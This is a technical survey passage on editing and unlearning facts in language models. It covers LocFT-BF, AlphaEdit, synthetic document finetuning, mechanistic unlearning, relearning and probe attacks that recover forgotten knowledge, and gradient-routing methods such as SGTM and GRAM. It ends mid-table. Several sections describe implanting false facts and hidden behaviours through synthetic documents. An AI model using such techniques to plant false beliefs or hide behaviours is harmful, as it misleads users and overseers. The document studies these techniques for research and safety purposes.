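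Researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-and-answer dataset. When they trained on one fact at a time, the model ended up correctly answering 96% of questions about the last fifth of the facts but only 51% about the first fifth, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. When they made repeated passes over all the facts instead, it answered 97 to 99% correctly in every fifth.

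Changing only the order of updates, while still updating on single examples, raised the standard method FT-M's overall success from 75.3% to 99.7% and its success on reworded questions from 67.2% to 91.8%. Another method rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. A third stayed near zero because it trained on only the last token of each answer, a problem that changing the order could not fix. Larger batches then reduced the damage to the model's general ability, but also slightly reduced success on reworded questions.

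The method with these changes and a better choice of location is called LocFT-BF. Yang and colleagues compared it with other editors on 3,000 facts. To avoid the testing flaws described earlier, they had the models write their own answers and trained every method to stop after the answer. The table gives percentages for ZsRE. General ability is an average over five standard tests. RLEdit uses a second network that learns to produce edits.

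| Method | Llama-3-8B: edited questions | Rewordings | General ability | Qwen2.5-7B: edited questions | Rewordings | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 47.6 | 60.7 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 74.4 | 59.1 |

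Across three models and three datasets, LocFT-BF beat the next best method on the edited questions by an average of 34 percentage points. When used to edit 100,000 facts in a 72-billion-parameter model, it had 99.8% success on the edited questions and 57.6% on rewordings. These tests don't measure depth in Slocum and colleagues' sense, since nobody argued with the models or asked them to reason from the new facts.

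### Fine-tuning a single matrix

LocFT-BF trains only one matrix in Llama-3-8B, the second MLP matrix of layer 22, which holds about 59 million of the model's 8 billion weights, or 0.7%. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the same kind of matrix, but they calculate the change with a formula instead of training. LocFT-BF's success is therefore not evidence that a good edit has to change the whole network.

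Yang and colleagues chose where to fine-tune by trying each of 160 parts of Llama separately, and they did the same with two other models. Fine-tuning nearly any one part could teach the model the edited answers almost perfectly, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can succeed in many layers.

The locations differed more on other measures. Models handled reworded prompts best after training in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, and after training a whole layer or a whole MLP instead of one matrix. Training only one MLP matrix, especially in a later layer, preserved general ability best. The researchers prioritised general ability because they reasoned that extra wordings in the training data could make up for weaker performance on reworded prompts. They usually recommend training the second MLP matrix in a later layer, although layer 6 was best for Qwen2.5-7B.

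### Is the comparison fair?

In Slocum and colleagues' study, SDF used about 20 million tokens of text for each fact, while AlphaEdit used a list of short claims. The text for each fact cost about $80 to generate with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. AlphaEdit was designed for statements with a compact subject and object, such as a country and its capital, and is poorly suited to a detailed story. When the subject's name comes after a long preamble, AlphaEdit ties the new answer to a vector that also carries the preamble. When the claims are given less context, the model can't connect them.

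Giving AlphaEdit many rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve its results, so a lack of examples alone doesn't explain its failure. SDF seems to implant complex stories better than AlphaEdit does, but its advantage may not be as large for a simple fact such as a new capital city.

In the editing benchmarks, the imbalance favours fine-tuning instead. LocFT-BF can return to every fact, while a sequential editor handles each batch only once. Yang and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that a developer can keep a list of all corrections and retrain when new ones arrive.

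How practical it is to retrain on the full list of corrections depends on how often the developer does it. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per fact on Llama, and AlphaEdit took 12.31 seconds. If retraining time grows in proportion to the list, retraining with LocFT-BF after each of 3,000 corrections would take about two weeks in total, compared with about ten hours for AlphaEdit. Retraining after every 100 corrections would take about three and a half hours.

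SDF also has side effects that tests of the implanted fact would miss. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that models trained on synthetic documents became worse at telling real things from invented ones. On average, the versions of Qwen3-14B they trained to have hidden behaviours gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 3% for the original model.

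A tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used largely prevented this, but it weakened the trained behaviour. Nutter and colleagues propose training the model on the documents before it has learned to be an assistant, then adding the resulting weight change to the finished assistant. In a test with five false facts, this method implanted them somewhat less strongly (a score of 82 instead of 93) but avoided 73% of the confusion about made-up things and 94% of the loss in general ability.

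### Richer data or more weights?

Several experiments vary one factor and hold the other fixed. In one, Slocum and colleagues kept the training method and the total of 40,000 texts the same but changed how varied the texts were. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the description. Variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions but greatly improved its performance on tasks that required using the fact elsewhere. Paraphrases alone seem to be enough to teach a model to repeat a claim, but not to apply it widely.

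They also kept the documents the same and restricted what training could change. SDF used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and adds a low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix. Reducing the rank from 64 to 1 divides the number of trainable parameters by 64. The rank-1 model did much worse after one pass over the documents, but did well after ten.

That result is striking because ROME's edit to a matrix also has rank one. A rank-one change can implant a fact firmly if it is learned from enough varied text. But LoRA normally changes matrices in many layers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether changing one matrix would be enough.

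Yang and colleagues ran a similar pair of tests on short facts. The table gives success on CounterFact's reworded prompts, which put irrelevant text before the original prompt. They used a different software package for the last two rows than for the first two.

| Weights trained | Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One location | One prompt per fact | 33.2% | 39.5% | 11.8% |
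| One location | Five more prompts with random text in front | 50.9% | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| One location, second package | One prompt per fact | 71.5% | 58.6% | 41.8% |
| All weights, second package | One prompt per fact | 95.1% | 95.7% | 76.2% |

Using more varied prompts and training more weights each help when the other is held constant. The benefit from varied prompts may be narrow, because the added prompts had the same form as the test. Training all the weights also damaged general ability, which fell to 31.5% in Llama and 15.6% in Mistral, compared with 56.6% and 41.7% when training one location in the same package. A lower learning rate might have limited the damage.

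Changing the software alone raised Llama's score by 38 points, more than either varied prompts or training all the weights did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from details such as how the two packages average the loss. Because the software has such a large effect, we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit comes from data and how much from the number of weights trained.

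Studies up to late 2026 have held fixed either how much of the network changes or how varied the training text is, but none of these has varied both together and then tested how deeply the fact was implanted. An experiment to do this would train a single MLP matrix on Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 varied documents, train the whole network on the same documents, and repeat both with plain paraphrases. It would then test all four models with the same arguments and reasoning tasks. If training the single matrix on the varied documents worked as well as training the whole network on them, a local change could implant a fact as deeply as a global one, and AlphaEdit's weakness would come from how it calculates the change.

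## Is forgetting more durable when only the responsible components are changed?

Training a single matrix can teach a model thousands of new answers. Forgetting is a harder test, because the old answer must not return when someone asks in another format or retrains the model. The main evidence that localized training helps comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). Training only the layers that look a fact up produced a change that carried over to other formats better than training components chosen by their effect on the output. A later study found no benefit from training the right weights instead of an equal number of random ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because forgetting produced by training random components also held up fairly well when Guo and colleagues retrained their edited models.

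### Lookup and readout

Guo and colleagues build on research that divides factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, when a prompt names an athlete, MLPs in early layers add information about the athlete, including their sport, to the residual stream. In the readout stage, later attention heads and MLPs move the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer of the required form.

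A small example shows why the stage matters. Suppose the lookup writes "basketball" into the stream with strength s, and a given question format reads it with strength r. The margin in favour of "basketball" is

margin = r × s − 2.

| Change to the model | Completing a sentence (r = 2) | Multiple choice (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 2) | +2 | +1 |
| Switch off the readout for sentences | −2 | +1 |
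| Switch off the lookup (s = 0) | −2 | −2 |

Both edits pass a test that uses sentences, but only the lookup edit also changes the multiple-choice answer, because both formats depend on s. It would also change the answer in any untested format that used the same lookup.

Retraining on half of the athletes should also affect the two edits differently. All athletes share the readout, so this retraining can repair it and bring back the answers for the other half. The lookup is specific to each athlete, so the retraining should not restore it for the other half.

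This reasoning assumes that the model looks up each fact in one place. Shone and Dunlap found several separate paths to a single fact, and a lookup outside the trained layers would still work after training.

### How Guo and colleagues chose what to train

Guo and colleagues used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their first dataset covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find where the models look up an athlete's sport, they trained a probe at every layer to read the sport. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B and from layer 2 to layer 8 in the other two models, so they trained the MLPs in those layers. Some attention heads also affected the sport information, but they left them out because heads may have other functions.

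For the second dataset, CounterFact, they used path patching because the answers are too varied for a probe of this kind. Path patching corrupts only what one component sends to another and measures the effect on the answer. They first looked for components that act directly on the answer's logit and took these to be the readout. They then looked for MLPs whose influence passes through the readout and took those to be the lookup.

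They compared the lookup MLPs with components that causal tracing and attribution patching had picked for their effect on the final answer. They also tried random components, random MLPs, all the MLPs, and the whole model. The lookup, output-based and random sets held equal numbers of weights. In each case they fine-tuned only the chosen components, minimising

λ₁ × loss on the new answers + λ₂ × loss on other facts + λ₃ × loss on general text,

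where the three λs set the balance.

These edits are only loosely local. The lookup set for 16 CounterFact facts contains about 1.1 billion weights. The output-based sets for the same facts include some of those weights, 36% for causal tracing and 9% for attribution patching.

### Answers in a new format

In the main sports task, Guo and colleagues changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes to one of the other two sports. The model learned the new answers in the training format whichever set of components was edited. Only the lookup edit carried over to multiple-choice questions to a meaningful degree. In their main comparison, the model gave the new answer to these questions over 40% more often after the lookup edit than after the other methods.

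On CounterFact, with 16 or 64 facts changed, the lookup edit again did best on multiple choice. It also did best on paraphrases when all the facts were edited together, but training random components did better when 64 facts were edited in four successive batches. Edits to other components affected similar facts that should have stayed the same slightly more than the lookup edit did.

In another task, they trained models to forget the sport of every basketball player without teaching them a new sport in its place. The table gives the share of questions the models answered correctly, so lower numbers in the first two columns mean more forgetting.

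| Components trained | Basketball players, training format | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

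The model edited by attribution patching is a clear case of suppression. It never gave the old answer in the training format but still chose it on three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model gave results much closer to those of the lookup edit than either output-based method did.

The gap between 11.0% and 19.6% is less informative. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so both models avoid the right answer more than a model without the information would. Because every forgotten fact has the same answer, a model could get these scores by learning to avoid the word "basketball", without losing any information about the players. Editing individual athletes' sports to different ones is a better test, since avoiding one word doesn't help there.

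The last row is not a fair estimate of what random components can do. That model had hardly learned the task, and Guo and colleagues had reused the learning rate they tuned for causal tracing instead of tuning one for the random set.

Damage to general ability was small with every method. After the lookup edit, the model scored 1.8 points higher on MMLU than after training the whole model, and 0.1 to 1.1 points higher than after the other methods.

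### Retraining and probes

Guo and colleagues then applied Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining each model on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after the causal tracing edits, compared with about 20% after the lookup edit. If these figures are accuracies, the 20% does not show that any knowledge survived, because guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time.

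However, the paper's appendix describes training the whole model, all MLPs, random MLPs or random components as competitive with the lookup edit on this test. The result is therefore good evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output, but much weaker evidence that the lookup layers are special. The test was also small, with 16 athletes split into halves of eight.

Guo and colleagues' other tasks didn't show which method made forgetting more durable. When a model had to forget a whole sport, retraining on half of its players restored all the answers under every method, because all the players had the same answer. On CounterFact, retraining restored no more than 7% under any method, and Guo and colleagues suspect it was too weak.

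The probes gave a more consistent result. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After the output-based edits, the probes still recovered the true sport from the early layers, with peak accuracy near 100%. They were least accurate after the lookup edit, which also made the new sport appear earlier in the network. The choice of layers partly explains this result, because Guo and colleagues had selected the sports lookup layers by finding where such probes begin to work. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or random MLPs did about as well as the lookup edit.

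They also tried to recover the old answers with a soft prompt, a short series of input vectors that they optimised on half of the edited facts. This mostly failed against every method. In Gemma-2-9B, it recovered over 60% of the old sports after output-based edits, but less than 40% after edits to the lookup, all MLPs or the whole model.

A further experiment tested whether the size of the edit explained the results, by switching off individual weights instead of training them and comparing edits of equal size. The lookup edits still held up best in other formats. The locations of the switched-off weights only partly support the account of lookup and readout. For CounterFact, the unrestricted search switched off 1.3% of the weights in the readout heads and 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs, as that account predicts. The search within the causal tracing set switched off nearly equal shares,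 0.11% and 0.13%. Causal tracing may therefore have done so badly for some reason other than concentrating on the readout.

### When researchers know which weights are responsible

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the lookup happens. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by deciding in advance which weights would hold the facts. They used TOFU's invented authors and two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct:

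1. They fine-tuned the whole model on 90% of the authors.
2. They picked 10% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only the output vectors of those neurons on the remaining authors.
3. They made the model unlearn those remaining authors, either by training the same vectors or by training an equal number of randomly chosen vectors outside that set.

If localization helps, unlearning should work better when applied to the vectors that learned the facts. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds and four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU.

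Comparing unlearned models is awkward because a method can usually remove more knowledge by damaging the model more. Lee and colleagues therefore blended each unlearned model with the original in steps of 5% to get a curve of forgetting against retention. They measured both with extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the tester must supply before the model correctly completes the rest. If a model correctly completes a 20-token answer after the first five tokens, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. A larger area under the curve means a better trade-off. Their second score was TOFU's forget quality at the point where the model's general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its starting value.

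The choice of region made almost no difference. With NPO on Llama, the area was 0.619 for the responsible vectors and 0.625 for the random ones. Across both models, both scores and all four methods, the responsible vectors had the better average in nine of 16 comparisons. The p-values ranged from 0.31 to 0.72, so none of the differences was close to statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues also considered whether the losses explained the result, since they specify only what the model should output. They trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Even then, the random vectors could match the target about as well as the responsible ones.

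Lee and colleagues selected 10% of the vectors with each of three existing methods for finding the right weights, then applied NPO. Random selections of the same size gave better results in both models. In follow-up tests on Llama, one of the methods, WAGLE, sometimes had a slightly larger area than random selection, but its forget quality remained lower.

They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing a fixed set of weights. That holds for the scores they used, but it doesn't mean that training random vectors removes information as well as training the responsible ones. When they trained only the random vectors, the vectors that stored information about the forgotten authors didn't change. If the two models still score the same, the scores can't show whether the information remains where it was originally stored. Retraining might show this, but their main experiments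 didn't include it.

Both kinds of model were also far from having forgotten. Lee and colleagues report negative forget-quality scores, so these must be logarithms of TOFU's p-value, with 0 the best possible. The scores were about −20 and −21 before unlearning and ranged from −8.6 to −14.3 afterwards, whichever region was trained. The experiment compares two ways of making a model forget partially, and the right location might matter more for a method that makes a model forget completely.

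### Why the results differ

Guo and colleagues compared different stages of the computation, whereas Lee and colleagues compared different neurons scattered throughout the network. A random 10% of all neurons will usually include many in the same layers as the responsible ones. Training this random set can change what those layers add to the stream, and the effect on later layers may not depend on which neurons made the change. So location could matter at the level of layers but not of single neurons.

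The models also learned the facts in different ways. They had learned the athletes' sports during their original training, but Lee and colleagues used fine-tuning to store the facts about the authors in vectors they had chosen. They acknowledge that the result may not extend to models trained with all weights free to change.

Results on planted facts may be a poor guide to facts from the original training, at least in very small models. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to detect when Pythia-70M was processing text it had memorised in its original training, such as the wording of software licences. They then fine-tuned the model to memorise a new string. Although the model could reproduce the string almost perfectly, the probe's accuracy on it was 50% at all but one depth, where it was 52%.

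The aims of training also differed. In most of their tasks, Guo and colleagues taught a specific new answer, which the lookup layers can write in place of the old one. Lee and colleagues mostly made the old answer less likely or disturbed the activations, and there are many ways to do either.

The studies' findings on retraining barely conflict, because editing random MLPs worked nearly as well as editing the lookup MLPs in the one relearning test that could separate the methods. The main difference is in the evidence on other formats. The lookup edit had a clear lead when Guo and colleagues tested these, but Lee and colleagues didn't test them in their main experiments. Giving Lee and colleagues' models a multiple-choice test and then retraining them would take little effort and would help narrow this difference.

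### Planting private data in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) have come closest to that experiment so far, in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, by continuing the models' original kind of training. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights available for this purpose. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.

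The people to forget came from three groups, and the people to retain came from three others. Boglioni and colleagues then compared SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex with a method they call OracleGrad. MemFlex trains only the modules it identifies as relevant. OracleGrad is given the location of the weights that store information about the people to forget, and it uses gradient difference to change only those weights.

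To score precision, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set had changed more, or changed in a more telling direction, than a randomly chosen weight outside it, with 0.5 being chance level. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515 and OracleGrad 0.915. Yet judged by its answers, the model forgot the addresses almost as thoroughly with SimNPO as with OracleGrad, though it lost slightly more general ability. This agrees with Lee and colleagues that a model can stop giving an answer without much change to the weights that learned it.

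The models differed more after retraining. Boglioni and colleagues trained each one to answer questions about other people, then asked it up to 200 times for the details of each of 100 forgotten people. The AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked large portions of the email addresses, the SimNPO model leaked some, and the OracleGrad model leaked the fewest. But for phone numbers and driving licences, the SimNPO model was as robust to this retraining as the OracleGrad model.

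The email result suggests that forgetting lasts longer when only the responsible weights are changed, but OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their losses as well as in which weights they change. The main comparison also lacks Lee and colleagues' control, which here would be a model trained with gradient difference on an equal number of random weights. Some of OracleGrad's durability may therefore come from its loss or from changing fewer weights.

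The set-up also favours a precise method, because information about the people to forget and the people to retain was stored in separate weights by design. In an ordinary model, many facts may share the same weights, so changing those weights to remove one fact could damage others that should stay.

### Which weights move and how far

All the experiments so far restrict training to a chosen region. Another approach is to let a method change any part of the model, then see which properties of the change predict that it will last. According to *Distance Is Not Enough*, Siddiqui and colleagues argued in 2025 that unlearning is more durable the farther it moves the model's weights from their original values. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

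Distance has an obvious weakness as a predictor. Adding random noise to every weight moves a model a long way and destroys its other knowledge too. The researchers behind *Distance Is Not Enough* therefore ask whether an edit changes weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. For a weight W, let f and r be the typical strength of its input on text from the two sets. Its importance for each is

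forget importance = |W| × f / r

retain importance = |W| × r / f.

If |W| is 0.5 and the input is three times as strong on the forget set, the values are 1.5 and about 0.17. The researchers then measure how closely the pattern of squared weight changes matches each kind of importance. The score is the forget match minus the retain match. A high score means the edit concentrated on weights the model uses mainly for the material to be forgotten.

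Edits to only the responsible components should last because retraining updates each weight in a linear layer in proportion to the strength of its input. If that input is zero throughout the retraining text, the weight doesn't change and the edit survives. The protection weakens when someone retrains the model on the forgotten material, because that text activates the same inputs again.

The researchers tested both predictors on 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama 3.2 models, excluding those that had collapsed. They retrained each model on a mixture of forget and retain data and measured how much its extraction strength on the forgotten authors rose. This rise had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the new score and −0.36 with distance, so the new score was more reliably associated with less relearning. Some of the models were made with FRP, a pruning method the researchers had designed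 on the same principle. Without those models, the correlations were −0.74 for the new score and −0.10 for distance.

FRP sets weights to zero if they matter for the forget set but matter little for the retain set. The table compares FRP with other methods on the 3-billion-parameter model. Lower extraction strength means better forgetting, and the first row gives results for a model that never trained on the forgotten authors.

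| Model | Distance moved | Extraction strength before retraining | After retraining | Usefulness after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on them | – | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.651 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Gradient difference | 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.553 | 0.660 |
| Selective Pruning | 191.9 | 0.187 | 0.443 | 0.618 |
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.664 |
| FRP | 162.3 | 0.093 | 0.195 | 0.600 |

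RMU and NPO moved the weights equally far, but RMU's model relearned far more. Selective Pruning, an earlier method, moved the weights farther than FRP did, yet its forgetting was less durable. Both comparisons suggest that the distance the weights move is not enough to explain how durable the forgetting is.

The results don't show that the distance the weights move is irrelevant, because FRP also moved them about a hundred times as far as the fine-tuning methods did. The new score mainly separates pruning from fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that it ranks the fine-tuning methods only coarsely. Because the comparison includes just two pruning methods, much of the high correlation may come from the difference between zeroing weights and training them.

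FRP's more durable forgetting came with a loss of general knowledge. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, FRP reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 58.3% to 42.9%, and retraining on harmless text didn't raise it again. After RMU, the same retraining raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. However, FRP also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, whereas RMU left it almost unchanged. FRP's forgetting was also incomplete, since 42.9% is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

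### Edits to one head or one matrix

If precise editing were enough to remove a memory, it should work best in a model small enough for researchers to trace the memory to a single component. Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 parameters to recite a secret. Causal tracing led them to one of its 32 attention heads. Editing only that head, which holds 0.76% of the parameters, reduced the probability of the secret from 1 to about 0.0001.

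They then tested how many steps of training on the secret would bring its probability back above 0.9, after edits in different places:

| Place of the edit | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2 |
| Attention head's value matrix | 1 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feed-forward block | 3 |
| Token embeddings | 2 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that none of the edits made the secret any harder to relearn. But their figures are hard to interpret because they include no step count for a model that had never learned the secret, and such a small network might learn a short string in a few steps anyway. The unedited model also needed two steps, which is odd because it could already recite the secret.

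The edit did survive training that left the secret out. During 50 steps of training on background text, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.003 in the edited model. This contrasts with Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining on some facts brings back others. Here there was only one secret, so training could not bring back related secrets and thereby undo a suppression they all shared.

Rupa and Andy also compared a local change with a broader one. They took a version of the network that had memorised nine strings and trained it to make its activations on memorised and ordinary text look alike. When they applied this training only to the three heads that mattered most for recall, the model stopped reciting the strings and lost no general ability, but a probe could still identify memorised text with 83 to 89% accuracy. When they applied it to the whole residual stream, the probe's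 accuracy fell to between 78 and 81%, but the model became worse at predicting other text. The probe detects only that the model has memorised a text, not what the text says, so these percentages don't measure how much of the content remains.

LUNAR, a method for full-sized models, is about as local as an unlearning method can be. It retrains a single MLP matrix so that the model replies that it doesn't know when asked about the forgotten material. It passed its developers' tests, which included attacks that require access to the model's weights. But later tests on an older 7-billion-parameter model recovered much of the material, both through further training and through changes to the activations. The knowledge was still in the model, and the further training restored access to it mostly by changing earlier layers, leaving the edited matrix largely as it was.

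### Using fact editors to unlearn

Fact-editing methods can directly replace an answer with a refusal, which is LUNAR's aim. *Editing as Unlearning*, an AAAI 2026 paper, treats unlearning as an edit whose new answer is "I don't know" or something similar. It compares ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and other editors with fine-tuning methods designed for unlearning. AlphaEdit and WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory, performed strongly against those methods, particularly on knowledge from the original training. Their refusals also read more naturally than those of many unlearning methods.

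An editor may thus be the better tool for a developer who wants a model to decline certain questions politely. But a refusal is weak evidence that the information is gone. In Boglioni and colleagues' tests on planted email addresses, AlphaEdit produced less forgetting than any other method and was among the most vulnerable to retraining. When they applied it more aggressively, it suppressed the details of people the model was meant to remember almost as much as those of people it was meant to forget. The test profiles all have the same structure, which may make them unusually hard for AlphaEdit to separate, so it could do better on more varied facts.

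## Can a model be trained so that a later edit truly removes knowledge?

Precise edits to a finished model are difficult because training can spread a topic over weights that other topics also use. A developer who controls the original training can instead choose where the model will store a topic and delete those weights afterwards. In the best test so far, a model edited this way took as long to relearn biology as one trained without the biology articles. The method reduces general performance somewhat, and the developer has to decide before training what to make removable.

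### Reserving weights for one topic

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed this approach, called gradient routing, in 2024. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight, and the gradient determines the size and direction of each change. *Gradient routing*, a post about the method, explains that the user can multiply the gradient at any point in the network by a number chosen for each piece of text. Multiplying by zero stops the text from changing the weights behind that point.

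Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their main experiment they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for the topic they planned to remove. They then sorted the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn from it |
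|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | Off | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The first rule keeps the topic out of the rest of the network. The second trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them does little damage. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. This is an ablation like those in earlier sections, except that the network was trained for it from the start.

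Cloud and colleagues' version blocked gradients at the activations in some layers. This disturbed the training of other components and still let text on the topic change the matrices that write to the residual stream. When Shilov and colleagues tested this version, the model finished training only about as far along as a model trained on filtered text had been after 20% of its training. SGTM instead calculates all gradients normally, then discards those for the protected weights.

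Blocking gradients doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights are independent of the forgotten text. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), a paper on retrieval models, points out that data can also affect a model through quantities that gradients don't update, such as running averages of activations. SGTM has a more obvious route, since unlabelled text on the topic can change every weight.

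### What happens to text with the wrong label?

When a data filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues tested whether SGTM handles such misses better. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish, and deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled.

With 20% of it unlabelled, the model saw 144 million tokens of Spanish that were free to change any weight. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. The researchers call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

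leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token it misses counts in full. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once the reserved weights begin to specialise in Spanish, they respond to it even when it has no label. Unlabelled Spanish then mainly changes those weights and leaves less for the others to learn. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced larger gradients, relative to weight size, in the reserved weights than in the others. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone can't explain why they learned so little Spanish. The direction of the updates probably matters too.

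Labels were missing at random in this experiment, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. If it misses texts that discuss virology in unusual terms, those texts may also fail to activate the reserved weights. Nobody has yet shown that absorption works in that case.

### How long the removal lasts and what it costs

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They identified biology articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, which labels whole articles and so misses biology within articles on other subjects. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). They also applied RMU, which disrupts activations on the unwanted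 topic, to a model trained on all the articles.

The table gives performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have done as well with 38% less training. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed in further training to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model.

| Model | Penalty on biology | On related subjects | On general knowledge | Relearning biology |
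|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 steps, 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 steps, 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 steps, 92 million tokens |
| RMU | – | – | – | 50 steps, 13 million tokens |

Knowledge counts as removed if restoring it takes about as much training as learning it afresh, and these figures allow a rough check. Biology made up 3.7% of the original model's 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. To catch up, the SGTM model needed two thirds of that amount of biology text, and the RMU model needed about a tenth.

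The SGTM model was slightly worse in general, though, which alone might make it relearn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by retraining filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge as the SGTM model. SGTM still took about as long to relearn as the weak filter. But its predictions on biology improved faster at first, which they interpret as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. A comparison with a more durable unlearning method would also help, because RMU relearned quickly in other studies too.

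SGTM's penalty in general knowledge was equivalent to 5% of training compute, or 6% by another figure in the paper. The filtered models gained on general knowledge because the researchers replaced the removed articles with more text on other subjects. SGTM's penalty was larger in medicine, chemistry and the environment, where it fell between those of the two filters.

The undeleted model would also have been a poor one to offer trusted biologists. Its penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, because so few weights had learned from the biology articles. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and fewer blocked gradients, reduced this penalty to 30%. Its penalty after deletion was 88%, so deletion removed somewhat less knowledge than in the stricter version.

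### Removable modules for several topics

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, aims to give different users different knowledge from the same model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every MLP layer for each topic. With four topics, a layer's output is

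core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + m₃ × module₃(h) + m₄ × module₄(h),

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. After training, the developer can delete a module for the general public and keep it for a vetted laboratory.

On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from it. In the paper's main experiment on real data, the core also learned from half of the batches on each special topic, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen during this step. Letting the core learn from more of these batches makes the complete model better at the topic but leaves more of the knowledge behind after the module is deleted. On ordinary text, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the core learns to work with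 or without it.

Roland and colleagues measure results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.77 means that a model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training. They first trained small models on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics removable. They compared GRAM with five models trained separately on filtered data and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training that makes a model's predictions on the text to be forgotten as uncertain as possible. They also tried adding LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to a model trained without the four topics.

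| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
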